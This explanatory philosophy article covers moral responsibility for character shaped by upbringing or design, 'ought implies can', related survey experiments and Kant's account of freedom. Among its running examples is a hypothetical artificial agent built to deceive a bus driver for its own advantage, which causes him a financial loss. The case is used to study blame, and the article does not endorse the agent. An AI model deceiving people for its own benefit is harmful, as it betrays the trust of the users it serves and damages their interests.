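# Moral responsibility when character was shaped by upbringing, training or design, and what "ought implies can" adds

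## What does it take to hold someone responsible?

An agent is morally responsible for an act when other people may properly praise or blame the agent for it. Most people think ordinary adults have the abilities this requires and infants and animals do not. People act from dispositions, which are lasting tendencies to notice, want, feel or do certain things, and a person's character is the set of dispositions that bear on conduct. Parents, teachers and circumstances shape much of that character before the person has any say, which raises an old question about whether the person is responsible for the resulting conduct. Aristotle discussed whether careless people are to blame for being careless, and philosophers have since extended the question to imaginary agents whose characters someone designed. A related difficulty comes from the principle that "ought implies can", which means that an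 agent ought to do something only if the agent can do it. If a person's character makes them unable to act decently, then by this principle they seem to have no duty to do so, and perhaps they are not to blame for failing.

An example helps keep these matters apart. A retired bus driver asks whether a savings scheme is safe, and the seller answers that the government guarantees every penny. The seller knows that no such guarantee exists, wants the commission, and knows what losing the money would mean to the driver. The driver invests £40,000 and loses it all. Suppose the seller could be any one of three agents.

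The swindlers' daughter grew up with parents who sold worthless insurance door to door. They took her along from the age of six and praised her when she learned to cry on cue, and she came to see strangers as people to take money from. The self-taught liar had honest parents. In his twenties he found that he was losing sales because of his scruples, so he practised small lies and then larger ones until lying no longer made him uncomfortable. The built liar is an artificial agent whose engineer gave it a disposition to deceive when deception is to its advantage. Suppose that it understands what it is doing as well as the two humans do.

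In each case, the liar says the same words with the same knowledge and motive, and causes the same loss. One liar acquired the disposition to lie from other people in childhood, another through their own effort, and another from a designer. Many readers will be somewhat inclined to judge them differently. It is hard to know how to interpret this inclination, partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

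### Causal, legal and moral responsibility

As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "What is a person responsible for?" can be a question about someone's duties, such as a parent's duty to care for a child, or about what to praise or blame them for afterwards. "Ought implies can" is a principle about duties. It implies that a seller who lied had a duty to tell the truth only if the seller could have told it. Whether the seller deserves blame for lying is a further question, because blame concerns what someone has already done or failed to do.

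Causal responsibility is the least demanding of the backward-looking senses. In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom give the examples of a hurricane that destroys a city and an infant who is sick on somebody's favourite shirt. Both cause damage without deserving blame. All three liars caused the bus driver's loss, and so, in a small way, did the printer who produced the brochures in good faith.

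Legal responsibility is different again. Civil liability obliges a party to compensate someone for damage, and it does not require an intention to harm. A person can be liable for an injury caused by a faulty product or a pet. Criminal law adds punishment, which expresses the state's disapproval of the offence and the offender. The bus driver might therefore recover his money from the firm that put the built liar to work, even if no one has settled whether the built liar is morally to blame. Caruso and Pereboom also describe role responsibility, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's term for the tasks that go with a post, and they accept that machines can have it. An AI used to find landmines is "responsible" for finding them in this sense, whether or not it can be blamed for anything.

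In 1996, the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability within moral responsibility, and most later work uses or attacks this distinction. An act is attributable to an agent if it expresses the agent's own character or values. An agent is accountable if other people may fairly make demands of it and sanction it for falling short. Levy's *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* summarizes Watson's view as holding that attributability concerns who the agent is and where it stands on questions of value, while accountability depends on whether sanctions would be fair.

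The lie shows that the swindlers' daughter cares very little what happens to the bus driver. Her childhood may explain this, but it is still true of her. It is less clear whether people may fairly make her suffer for it. Watson thought that it might count against holding someone to a standard if their circumstances had made it overwhelmingly hard to learn to respect it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, attributionists such as T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith think that meeting the conditions for attributability is enough to make an agent open to being held accountable. Some writers also distinguish answerability, which an agent has when it makes sense to ask, "Why did you decide to do that?", and to expect the answer to reveal the agent's reasons.

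People hold each other accountable largely through feelings. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Peter Strawson (1963) introduced the term "reactive attitudes" for feelings that respond to the good or ill will people show in their actions. If someone steps on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or in contempt, but the contempt arouses a resentment that the accident does not. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* draws a similar contrast: a person may be disappointed when the strap on an old bag breaks, but she feels betrayed only if she thinks someone broke it on purpose, with her in mind. Resentment is the reactive attitude of the person wronged, indignation is that of someone who sees another person wronged, and guilt is that of wrongdoers towards themselves. The bus driver resents the seller, his neighbour is indignant on his behalf, and the seller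 feels guilty if he still has a conscience.

### Two ways to justify blame

Why should the seller have to put up with any of this? One answer is that the seller deserves it. Pereboom calls desert "basic" when the agent would deserve blame or praise "just because she has performed the action", given an understanding of its moral status (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility*). Any good the blame might do is irrelevant. Another answer appeals only to that good. Moritz Schlick held in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is to ask where a motive can usefully be applied. On this account, people should blame the seller if doing so will lead the seller, or others like the seller, to lie less.

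The answers differ when blame has no effects. In one such case, the swindlers' daughter is dying, only the bus driver knows what she did, and his blaming her will change nobody's conduct, including his own. If she deserves blame in the basic sense, she still deserves it here, but Schlick's justification no longer applies because it depends on blame's effects. Critics also raise the opposite case, in which publicly blaming an innocent person would deter many swindlers.

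Daniel Dennett and Manuel Vargas have each defended a position between these two. On this account, people blame individual wrongdoers because they deserve it, and the practice of blame as a whole is worth keeping because it deters wrongdoing and helps to form moral agents. Wrongdoers still deserve blame, but not in the basic sense. This distinction matters for questions about character because a philosopher can deny basic desert without giving up blame altogether. Caruso and Pereboom deny that any human being has ever deserved blame in the basic sense, but they still want wrongdoers to face moral criticism that aims at reform and reconciliation.

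### Control, knowledge, excuse and exemption

Philosophers usually place two conditions on blame. The agent must have had the right sort of control over what it did, and must have known what it was doing or at least been in a position to know. Someone who flips a switch with no reason to expect that it will set off an explosion has caused the explosion but fails the knowledge condition. A seller who recites a guarantee under hypnosis fails the control condition.

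Both conditions need qualifying. A seller who avoids reading a contract so that he won't find out what it contains is at fault for his ignorance, and few people would accept it as a defence. A man may be too drunk to control what he does and still be to blame for it, because he chose freely to get drunk. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for grounding blame for an act in an earlier free choice that led to it. Knowledge can also mean knowledge of the facts or knowledge of right and wrong. The swindlers' daughter knows that the guarantee is false, but she may not believe that cheating a stranger is wrong. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have argued that moral ignorance of this kind removes blame unless it goes back to something the person did while knowing it to be wrong. Attributionists disagree, because the lie shows the same disregard for the bus driver whether or not she believes it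 is wrong.

Strawson sorted the pleas made for someone who fails a condition of responsibility into two groups, which philosophers, following Watson, now call excuses and exemptions. In offering an excuse, such as "He didn't know", "He was pushed" or "They left him no alternative", the speaker asks the injured party to see the injury differently. The agent is still someone from whom one expects ordinary regard, but is not to blame for this act because it did not show a lack of that regard. In offering an exemption, such as "He's only a child" or "His mind has been systematically perverted", the speaker asks the injured party to see the agent differently, as someone who is not a fit target of blame at all, either temporarily or permanently.

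If head office had sent the seller a convincing forgery of a government letter, the seller would have an excuse for that afternoon, and the bus driver could reasonably still expect honesty from the same person the next day. If the seller had been a six-year-old reading the line off a card, the seller would be exempt. Strawson thought people tend to adopt what he called the objective attitude towards exempt agents, seeing them as people to manage, treat, train or avoid. He wrote that one can fight such a person but not quarrel with him.

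Strawson thought that others also tend to see people in this way when they were "peculiarly unfortunate" in their formative circumstances. So on his account, a successful plea based on the daughter's childhood looks more like an exemption than an excuse. It spares her the bus driver's resentment, but to the extent that he takes up the objective attitude, he also stops treating her as someone he can reason with.

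### Determinism and two separate threats

The pleas so far concern particular people on particular occasions, but determinism would concern everyone. It is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, those laws and the state of the world a century before the bus driver was born settled that he would hear that lie from that seller. Compatibilism is the view that moral responsibility can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot.

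Neither compatibilism nor incompatibilism includes a claim about whether determinism is true. An incompatibilist may believe that determinism is false and people are responsible for much of what they do, or that it is true and they are responsible for nothing. Pereboom thinks people lack basic desert whether or not determinism is true. Strawson, who wanted to reconcile the two sides, said he did not know what the thesis of determinism is.

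Compatibilists hold that responsibility does not require freedom from prior causes, so they need to explain what it consists in. On the deep self view, people are responsible for what expresses the values or desires they identify with. Faraci and Shoemaker explain in *Good Selves, True Selves* that an act expresses this deep self when it both causally depends on it and accords with it. This excludes acts that come from stray impulses or compulsive urges.

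On the reasons-responsiveness view, responsibility depends on the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an act and to be guided by them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who developed the best-known version, look for this capacity in the psychological process that actually produced the act. They ask whether that process would have responded in an intelligible pattern to good reasons for acting differently, including moral ones.

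Two distinct threats to responsibility underlie these disputes. One is that the agent could not have acted otherwise, and the other is that the agent did not make the character it acted from. Incompatibilists who press the second often rely on the premise, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, that a person acts of her own free will only if she is the ultimate source of what she does. An agent can face either threat without the other, though determinism appears to raise both, since the causes of the lie run back through the liar's character to a time before the liar existed.

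The self-taught liar made his own character, at least in the everyday sense, since he chose the project, knew what it would do to him and saw it through. (Whether the everyday sense is enough is disputed, because he already had some character when he chose.) Thirty years later, the habit might run so deep that he is unable to tell a trusting customer the truth when he stands to earn a commission. He could not then have acted otherwise, because of a character he had made himself.

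The swindlers' daughter may be in the reverse position. Suppose that she had no part in forming her character, but that it inclines her to lie without forcing her to. Last spring she broke off the same sales talk halfway through because the customer sounded like her grandmother, and she told the woman to keep her money. She could have stopped with the bus driver too. Showing this would answer the worry that she had no alternative, but not the complaint that other people made her someone who lies so easily.

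The built liar's responsibility depends largely on what the engineer did. If the engineer gave it a strong preference for deceit that a good enough reason could still outweigh, then it could have told the truth, and only the worry about its character remains. If no reason could ever have outweighed the preference, its inability to tell the truth also threatens its responsibility. If the engineer gave it no preference for deceit, and let it revise its own dispositions over many years until it could no longer be honest, it would be much closer to the self-taught liar.

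## What does "ought implies can" say, and is it true?

Philosophers often state the principle without mentioning time, as Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) do in *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*. Many of the disputes concern when the agent must have the ability, so it helps to include a time: if at time t an agent ought to do A, then at t the agent can do A. The act may come later than t. For example, if the seller has a duty on Monday to send the bus driver a refund on Friday, then on Monday the seller must still be able to send it on Friday.

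People mostly use the principle in its logically equivalent contrapositive form: if at t the agent cannot do A, then it is not the case that at t the agent ought to do A. They argue that a person had no duty to do something because she was unable to do it. To conclude that she is also not to blame, they need a further premise, such as that people deserve blame only for failing in a duty.

Kant, after whom the principle is often named, accepted it, as did Henry Sidgwick, G. E. Moore and Derek Parfit. Henne and colleagues count Michael Stocker, Peter Graham and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (a co-author of their paper) among the few who have rejected it. Some of this disagreement arises because each word in the slogan has several meanings.

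### "Ought", "implies" and "can"

Suppose a lifeguard, alone on a remote beach, sees two swimmers drowning too far apart for her to save both. She has a duty to each and could save either, but because she cannot save both, the principle implies that it is false that she ought to save both. Defenders of the principle usually have in mind an all-things-considered "ought", which concerns what she should do once she has weighed everything relevant. People also use "ought" for a single consideration, such as a promise or a debt, that still has to be weighed against others. In that sense, a duty can more plausibly outlast the ability to fulfil it, as when a man with no money still owes his debts.

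An "ought" can also be objective or subjective. The objective "ought" depends on the facts, whether or not anyone knows them, and the subjective "ought" depends on the agent's evidence. If a current the lifeguard cannot see makes it impossible to reach one of the swimmers, the principle implies that she never had an objective duty to rescue him. Subjectively, she ought to set out, because all her evidence suggests that she will reach him. A defender of the principle who accepts this will probably say that her duty is to try, which she can do.

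"Implies" might mean entailment, as being a bachelor entails being male. R. M. Hare took it to mean presupposition, so that the question of whether someone ought to do something arises only if they can, just as the question of whether someone has stopped smoking arises only if they used to smoke. Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 1984 that "ought" only conversationally suggests "can". Telling you that you ought to catch the six o'clock train normally suggests that you can, because the advice would otherwise be pointless, but the speaker can cancel the suggestion without contradiction ("You ought to be on that train, though I know you can't make it now"). Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa, in *Does ought imply can?*, point out that these accounts lead to different predictions. If the link is entailment, inability rules out duty in every context. If it is a conversational suggestion, people should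 sometimes knowingly assert that someone has a duty they are unable to fulfil.

Of the principle's three words, "can" has the most readings. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) distinguishes ten versions of the principle and formalises them in a logic of agents who "see to it that" something is the case. The weakest requires only logical possibility, meaning that nobody has both a duty to bring something about and a duty to bring about its opposite. A stronger one requires that the thing could actually happen now. A man tied to a chair cannot open the window in this sense, although it is logically possible for him to do so. Even this version does not require that the agent could bring the thing about. An eclipse of the moon may be possible tonight, but nobody could have a duty to produce one.

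On the ability version, if it ought to be the case for agent i that φ, then it is possible that i sees to it that φ. The control version adds that it must also be possible that i sees to it that not-φ, so people have only duties they are able to break. A woman so honest that she could not deceive the bus driver would then have no duty to tell him the truth, which is hard to believe. Van Berkel and Lyon themselves call this version "perhaps too strong".

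They also work out which versions imply others. The ability version implies the versions about actual and logical possibility, but not the other way round. On a more modest version, what is obligatory *ought* to be within the agent's power. This is independent of the ability version, so someone could hold it while admitting that people sometimes have duties they cannot fulfil. Disputes about blame are usually about ability, often together with opportunity. A strong swimmer locked in an office has the ability to swim but no opportunity to save anyone from drowning. Peter Vranas, one of the principle's main recent defenders, requires both ability and opportunity.

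### Why believe it?

One argument for "ought implies can" is that someone who asks "What ought I to do?" wants help choosing among the things they could do, and an answer outside those options doesn't help. Kurthy and colleagues make the related point that people ordinarily seem to regard obligations as constraints that regulate behaviour, and it would be rather incoherent to think such a constraint still applies when the person cannot carry out the action.

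This argument works well for the "ought" of someone deciding what to do, but it is less clear that it covers every "ought". When the bus driver's neighbour remarks a year later that the seller ought to have told the truth, she is assessing what the seller did, not guiding anyone's decision. A defender might therefore restrict the principle to first-person judgements about the present and future. Henne and colleagues reply that the words mean the same in the first person as in the third, so anyone who restricts the principle has in effect abandoned the universal claim.

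Another argument for the principle is that it seems unfair to demand what people cannot do. Roman lawyers had a maxim that there is no obligation to do the impossible, and the philosopher Onora O'Neill writes that nobody can be obliged "to grow wings and fly". A critic of the principle can reply that the duty still stands, but that it would be unfair to blame anyone who was unable to fulfil it. For example, a teacher can be fair to a pupil who is too sick to pass an exam without lowering the pass mark, as long as she does not punish the pupil for failing.

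Some of the principle's defenders seem to have drawn conclusions about duty too quickly from claims about blame. Henne and colleagues quote J. Brown, who wrote in 1977 that "ought" surely implies "can", since we do not blame people for failing to do what they were unable to do. As they reconstruct it, the argument assumes that agents are not blameworthy for failing to do what they cannot do, and that agents ought to do only what they would be blameworthy for not doing. The assumption about duty is doubtful because people often seem to fail in a duty blamelessly, for example by giving a patient the wrong medicine from a bottle that someone else mislabelled. The assumption about blame is doubtful because agents may be blameworthy when they caused their own inability.

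### Self-inflicted inability

A man borrows £500 and promises to repay it on Friday. On Thursday he loses all his money at a casino, and by Friday he cannot raise the £500. If "ought implies can" is true, he has no duty on Friday to pay his creditor that day. He seems to have escaped an obligation by gambling, and a critic will say that any principle that allows this is false. Similarly, Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away, but he no longer feels like going and decides to stay at home until 11.45, when it is too late to arrive on time.

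Defenders such as Vranas answer that the duty existed earlier and then lapsed, because the principle links what someone ought to do at a given time to what he can do at that time. On Wednesday the debtor ought to pay on Friday, and on Wednesday he can. At the casino he loses the ability to pay on Friday, so he no longer has a duty to do so. He has still done wrong, because on Thursday he broke a duty not to make himself unable to keep his promise. He may also acquire new duties, such as telling the creditor at once and paying when he next has money. The creditor can still blame him for the missed payment, because it resulted from what he freely did in the casino.

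The reply removes the suggestion that the debtor gets away with something. Critics can still complain that it oddly locates the wrong in what he did on Thursday, when the creditor minds not being paid on Friday and might not care at all how the debtor spent Thursday. A defender can partly accommodate this by saying that on Wednesday the debtor had a duty to pay on Friday, and that on Friday he fails to do what that duty required. The two sides then agree about nearly everything, including that he did wrong, deserves blame and must make amends. They disagree about whether "He ought to pay today" is true on Friday morning. The defender seems right if the sentence is meant to help the debtor decide what to do on Friday, since it is useless for that, but the sentence seems true if it is meant to state what the creditor may still hold against him.

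In *"Ought" and Ability* (2011), Graham uses a different kind of case, based on judgements about when it is permissible to stop someone by force. Suppose a surgeon is about to kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five people who will otherwise die. A bystander may use force to stop her, even though the five will then die. The natural explanation is that she ought not to kill the patient. Now suppose she is acting under a compulsion she cannot resist. It still seems permissible to stop her. If the explanation is the same, she ought not to kill the patient even though she cannot refrain, and the principle is false.

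One might reply that the patient's right not to be killed is enough to explain why the bystander may step in. After all, people may shield someone from a falling rock, even though the rock has no duties. But stopping the surgeon results in five deaths and requires using force on someone who cannot help what she is doing. It is less obvious that a bystander may deflect a rock away from one person if five others would die as a result. The strength of Graham's objection therefore depends on whether the patient's right alone can justify intervening despite the deaths and the use of force, or whether the surgeon must also be acting wrongly. Because the surgeon did nothing to bring on her compulsion, a defender of "ought implies can" cannot answer by pointing to an earlier duty that she broke.

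### Asking people

Many philosophers have said that the principle is part of what "ought" means. Henne and colleagues propose a test for such claims. If "bachelor" entails "male", competent speakers who know that Pat is not male will deny that Pat is a bachelor. Likewise, if "ought" entails "can", competent speakers who know that someone can't do something will deny that the person ought to do it.

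Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri published eight experiments on this question in 2015. In the first, Walter promises to pick up his friend Brown from the airport but has a serious car accident and is physically unable to do so. Participants chose among four statements, which combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". Eighty per cent chose the statement that Walter is obligated to pick Brown up but is not physically able to. Buckwalter's review *Ability, Responsibility, and Global Justice* describes another experiment, in which a small girl falls into a pond in a secluded part of a park and only Michael is nearby. When Michael could swim to her, 83% said that he was obligated and able. When a sudden paralysis in his legs prevented him, 78% said that he was obligated but unable. His inability made hardly any difference to whether people thought he was obligated.

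Vladimir Chituc and colleagues (2016) used two versions of the story of Adams and his lunch to test whether being at fault for his lateness affects whether people think he still ought to go. In one his car breaks down on the way, and in the other he deliberately stays at home too long. Participants rated from −50 to 50 how much they agreed that, at 11.45, it is still true that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. 68% disagreed when the car broke down, but 60% agreed when Adams had made himself late. One participant said, "Adams won't be ABLE to but he still OUGHT to".

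Their other two experiments examined what drives these answers. In a version where the agent was not at fault, they found a weak correlation between people's "ought" and "blame" ratings (0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match) and no significant correlation between "ought" and "can" (0.07). They concluded that people judge what someone ought to do partly by whether he is to blame. The third experiment was about a trip to the cinema, and participants again tended to say that the agent ought to arrive on time only if he had made a promise and it was his own fault that he could not keep it. But when Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed the data from this experiment, they found a correlation of 0.32 between "ought" and "can". Both correlations between "ought" and "can" come only from participants who had already disagreed that the agent could keep the promise. Their "can" ratings had limited room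 to vary, so it is hard to learn much from either correlation.

### Does the wording produce the answers?

Kurthy and colleagues suspected that Buckwalter and Turri's participants were summarising the story. Walter is obligated at the start and unable at the end, so "obligated, but not able" describes the whole story well. They gave 123 people the airport story with different sets of answers. With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated, but not able". When the choice was between "obligated, even if he is not able" and "not obligated, because he is not able", 5% said he was obligated and 88% said he was not. When each answer simply put the inability before the obligation, people split almost evenly.

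They also asked participants what they had meant. Of the 31 who chose "obligated, but not able" and accepted that Walter was literally unable to go, 23 said they did not mean that he was still obligated after the accident. One wrote that he "WAS obligated". Kurthy and colleagues then took four of Buckwalter and Turri's stories, made the inability more explicit, and asked whether the person was still obligated "under these circumstances".

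| Story | Buckwalter and Turri: obligated but unable | Kurthy and colleagues: not obligated |
|---|---|---|
| Walter, in hospital, cannot collect Brown | 80% | 99% (126 of 127 people) |
| A paralysed playground worker cannot remove broken glass | 98% asked about "duty", 88% asked about "ought" | 86% of 86 people |
| A lifeguard cannot reach both swimmers | 93% | 79% of 42 people |
| A paralysed man cannot save a drowning girl | 88% | 73% of 41 people |

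The phrase "because he is unable" might lead people to deny the obligation, so for the playground story, half the participants saw the same choices without any mention of inability. Of these, 84% still answered "not obligated", compared with 88% of those who saw the longer wording. Participants' comments also suggest that some of those who insisted on the obligation were answering a different question. They wrote that the lifeguard should at least try to save both swimmers, or that the paralysed man should overcome his fear.

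This is good evidence that Buckwalter and Turri misinterpreted many of the original answers, but it does not undermine all their results. In some of their stories, the man by the pond had been paralysed since birth, so he could not have saved the girl at any earlier time, yet participants still ascribed the obligation to him at high rates. Kurthy and colleagues also did not test any case in which the agent was at fault. They suggest that Chituc's participants may have misread Adams's rather strange behaviour, but they offer no data for this, and they limit their own conclusion to inability that is not self-imposed.

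Turri, in *How "Ought" Exceeds but Implies "Can"*, tried to avoid the ambiguity by having 118 participants drag bars along a timeline to show how long various statements stayed true. The statements were about Alex, who has promised to deliver a document by 4 p.m. In one version, he has to drive it there and must leave by 3 p.m. On average, the bar for "Alex can still deliver the document by 4pm" ended at about 3.16, the bar for whether it was still worthwhile to encourage him at about 3.17, and the bar for his still having a responsibility to deliver it at about 4.09. When Alex could email the document up to the last minute, all three bars ended close to 4 p.m.

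Turri explains this by saying that speakers use "ought" both to describe people's responsibilities and to encourage people to fulfil them. Inability makes encouragement pointless but leaves the responsibility in place. In another of his experiments, with 120 people, Alex's sister Julia tells him that he ought to deliver a package. Participants rated how far she was encouraging him at 5.83 out of 7 when he could just make it and 4.33 when he could not. Their ratings of how far she was describing his moral obligation were nearly the same in the two cases (4.88 and 5.08). Turri suggests that philosophers who find the principle obvious are thinking of encouragement, and those who find it obviously false are thinking of description.

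The timelines count strongly against the idea that people only ever mean an obligation that ended when the ability did, but they leave some doubt about what the participants thought had survived. The responsibility bar ended near 4 p.m. whether Alex needed an hour or a second to deliver the document, as we would expect if people were marking how long the promise ran. Turri had also switched from "obligation" to "responsibility" for this task. Kurthy and colleagues distinguish the obligations that normally come with a role from those in force at a particular moment, and we can draw a similar distinction for promises. Someone can think that Alex's promise still stands at 3.30 but deny that, all things considered, he should now drive across town.

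A larger experiment has not settled the matter. In *“Ought Implies Can,” Framing Effects, and “Empirical Refutations”*, Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi surveyed 1,070 people about a train passenger who stays seated when someone on crutches gets on. In the "unable" version, the passenger is asleep. Participants tended to agree that the sleeping passenger ought to give up the seat, with a median of 6 out of 7 when the passenger was described as "you" and 5 when described as "Alex". But they also tended to agree that the sleeping passenger *can* give up the seat (a median of 5), presumably because sleepers can wake up. Each participant also rated only one of the two statements. The experiment therefore does little to show that people assign duties to those they believe can't fulfil them.

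### What can a survey show about a concept?

Kissinger-Knox and colleagues nevertheless raise a good question about what any of these results could refute. To derive a prediction about survey answers from the principle, one must also assume that people's answers are free of bias and are a reliable guide to what follows from a concept. If the prediction fails, one of these assumptions may be false rather than the principle. They argue that the difference between answers about "you" and "Alex" is evidence of bias, because the passenger's duty should not depend on who the passenger is. In their view, the experiments show that the principle is not intuitive but leave open whether it is true.

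If the claim is that "ought" entails "can" in ordinary English, then what competent speakers say is the main evidence there could be, and a shift of one point between "you" and "Alex" is a weak reason to discard it. An entailment should also produce near-unanimity, as it would if people were asked whether a bachelor can be female, but 60% accepted that Adams ought to be at a lunch he could not reach. Even in the drowning-girl study by Kurthy and colleagues, 11 of 41 people said the man was still obligated, though about half of them seem to have thought that he could pull himself together. On balance, the experiments make strict entailment in ordinary speech unlikely. They fit better with a strong default, under which people take inability to cancel a duty unless the person is at fault or the question directs attention to a promise or a role.

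A philosopher may instead defend the principle as a moral claim about the all-things-considered "ought" of someone deciding what to do. Surveys have much less bearing on that claim, just as a poll could not settle whether eating meat is wrong. Henne and colleagues object that such a philosopher must explain what this special "ought" is and why anyone else should care about it. The argument from deliberation partly provides this explanation. People do need a notion of what to do now, given what is possible now, and the principle looks very plausible for that notion. But a philosopher who defends the principle this way cannot also treat it as true of every moral use of "ought".

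### Does blame imply can?

Buckwalter and Turri suggested that ordinary morality may contain a different principle, "blame implies can". Their participants mostly said that Walter was obligated but denied that he was to blame. Experimenters on the other side also found that participants assigned little blame. In the redesigned airport study, the average rating was 1.47 on a scale from 1 (no blame) to 7 (full blame), and 92 of the 127 participants chose 1.

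The two camps explain this leniency differently. Kurthy and colleagues argue that inability removes the obligation, so the person has done nothing wrong and there is nothing to blame him for. They note that participants who said the worker in the playground story was still obligated also blamed the worker more (3.67 on average, against 1.49). The other camp argues that the obligation remains and the inability is an excuse for not fulfilling it. In a study that Buckwalter reports, Turri told participants about a manager whose brain chemistry made it impossible for her to give a deserving employee a good evaluation. He asked whether she had no obligation, and so nothing to excuse, or had an obligation and a legitimate excuse for not fulfilling it. The overwhelming majority said she had an excuse.

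"Blame implies can" is weaker than "ought implies can" in the sense that anyone who accepts "ought implies can", and thinks that people deserve blame only for failing in a duty, must accept it too. Someone can accept "blame implies can" and still hold that a duty remains after the ability to fulfil it is gone. Like the original principle, it must specify when the person needs the ability. Participants agreed that the cinema-goer who deliberately waited until it was too late could not have arrived by six, yet they tended to blame him for not arriving. If blame required the ability at the moment of failure, they would have been mistaken, and so would anyone who blames a drunk driver for failing to brake in time. A more defensible version is that someone deserves blame for not doing A only if they could have done A or are themselves to blame for being unable to.

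The amended principle supports many of the conclusions people want to draw from "ought implies can". If someone else had made the swindlers' daughter or the built liar truly unable to tell the bus driver the truth (whether a character can do this to anyone is a separate question), they would not deserve blame for the lie, even if they still had a duty to be honest. Whether the seller still had that duty would matter to the bus driver. If so, the seller wronged him but has an excuse, and he can reasonably expect an apology. If not, what happened to him was closer to bad luck, at least as far as the seller is concerned, and any complaint he has is against whoever made the seller that way.

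## Why did Kant tie duty to a power to begin an action?

Immanuel Kant usually argued from duty to ability, whereas most of the arguments so far start from something a person cannot do and conclude that she has no duty to do it. He was certain that people have duties, and he inferred that they must be able to choose what duty requires, however their upbringing shaped them. This led him to credit people with a power to begin an action that no earlier event determines.

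### The power to begin

Kant accepted determinism about everything that happens in nature, including human conduct. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he wrote that if we knew all of a man's motives and every outside influence on him, we could calculate his future conduct as reliably as an eclipse. He thought this threatened duty, because earlier events settle what a person does now and the past is no longer in her power. Considered only as part of nature, she is therefore never free at the moment she acts.

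Kant rejected the common reply that an act is free if its causes are the agent's own ideas and desires, calling it a "wretched subterfuge". He compared this kind of freedom to that of a turnspit, a device for rotating meat over a fire, which also turns by itself once wound up. If each of a person's thoughts follows from an earlier state, and that state from a still earlier one, it makes no difference to Kant that the whole series occurs in her mind. He also counted a man's past actions, and the character they gave him, among the things no longer in his power. So as far as natural causes go, the self-taught liar is no freer than the swindlers' daughter.

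Kant thought duty requires spontaneity, which he also called transcendental freedom. Pereboom (2025), in *Kant on Free Will*, quotes the definition from the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781): "the power of beginning a state of itself". No earlier cause determines how the agent uses this power. A random event in the brain would not qualify, because the act has to come from the agent, and Kant dismissed uncaused events in nature as "blind chance". The definition does not include an ability to do otherwise. Kant thought God cannot do anything but the best and is still free, because nothing earlier in time determines what God does. He believed human beings also have a power to do or refrain as they please, and that nobody could be under an obligation without it.

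Kant linked duty to this power because he thought "ought" has no meaning for someone who looks only at the course of nature. An observer of nature can learn what has happened, is happening or will happen. When the bus driver's neighbour says that the seller ought to have told the truth, she means that something should have happened that natural causes made impossible. Kant argued that if her judgement is true, something other than those causes must be able to determine what people do, and he identified it with their reason.

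Kant added that an act someone ought to do must be "possible under natural conditions", but he thought these conditions limit only what a choice can bring about in the world and do not determine the choice itself. A seller with a broken jaw may be unable to say aloud that the scheme is unsafe, but on this view greed never makes a seller unable to say so.

### Two questions about a gallows

Kant thought that people cannot observe this power in themselves but learn of it through their duties. He imagines a man who claims that he cannot resist his lust when he has the chance to satisfy it. If asked whether he would control himself if he were to be hanged straight afterwards, the man will obviously say yes. Kant then asks whether the man could refuse to give false evidence against an honourable man if his prince threatened him with the same death. The man may not dare to say that he would refuse,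 but Kant thinks he must admit that he could.

The first answer shows only that a stronger desire can defeat a weaker one, since the fear of death holds the man back. Scholten (2020), in *Ought implies can, asymmetrical freedom, and the practical irrelevance of transcendental freedom*, compares this case to a test many courts use, which asks whether the defendant would still have committed the crime with a police officer at his elbow. In the second question, the man's love of life favours lying. He judges that he can refuse to lie because he is aware that he ought to, and Kant concludes that without the moral law the man would never have known that he was free.

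The man could be wrong about himself. Someone who has given in to every threat in his life might also say that he could refuse this one. Kant would answer that the man judges that he can refuse because he is aware that he ought to, not because of his record. Kant called our awareness of the moral law a "fact of reason", which we cannot derive from anything more basic. The example is therefore persuasive only to someone who is already certain that the man ought to refuse, even if he will die for it.

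### The malicious lie

In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant discusses a case much like that of the swindlers' daughter. Someone tells a malicious lie that causes some confusion in society. We first look for the causes of the lie, as we would for any natural event, and find a bad upbringing, bad company, a temperament insensitive to shame, carelessness, and whatever prompted the lie that day. We may conclude that these causes determined the lie.

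According to Kant, we still blame the liar, but not for his temperament, his circumstances or the life he led before. We set all of that aside and regard the lie as if he had started a new series of events with it. Kant's justification is that reason "could have and ought to have" determined him to act differently, regardless of those conditions. He thought reason was sufficient by itself even when every desire opposes it, rather than one influence among many that a bad enough childhood might outweigh. The fault is therefore entirely the liar's when he lies.

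Kant partly describes how people blame and partly says what entitles them to do it. The fact that people blame the liar does not show that they are entitled to, because they might do so out of habit, or because they have not really taken in what they learned about his childhood. Kant still has to explain how the liar could have told the truth if natural causes determined the lie.

### Empirical and intelligible character

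Kant's explanation depends on distinguishing things as they appear to us from things as they are in themselves. He argued that time, and with it the rule that every event follows from earlier ones, applies only to things as they appear. A thing's character, in his technical sense, is the law by which it acts as a cause. A person's empirical character is the pattern that others can observe and explain by her upbringing and temperament. Her intelligible character is the one she has as she is in herself, outside time. Nothing comes before a choice made outside time, so nothing earlier can determine it.

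Kant held that a man's whole observable life is the result of what he is in himself. In this sense he "makes for himself" his empirical character, which is why others may hold it against him. According to the Kant scholar Allen Wood, whose reading Scholten reports, saying that the liar could have told the truth means that he would have told it if he had chosen a different intelligible character, because his empirical character would then have been different too. This can be true even though the lie was inevitable given the empirical character he actually has.

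Kant thought conscience supports his account. A man may put a misdeed down to bad habits he carelessly let grow, and may even see it as their natural result, but he still reproaches himself if he knows he was in his senses at the time. He can also feel the pain of self-reproach over something he did long ago. Kant considered this pain legitimate because, by the standard of reason, it matters only whether the act was his, not when he did it.

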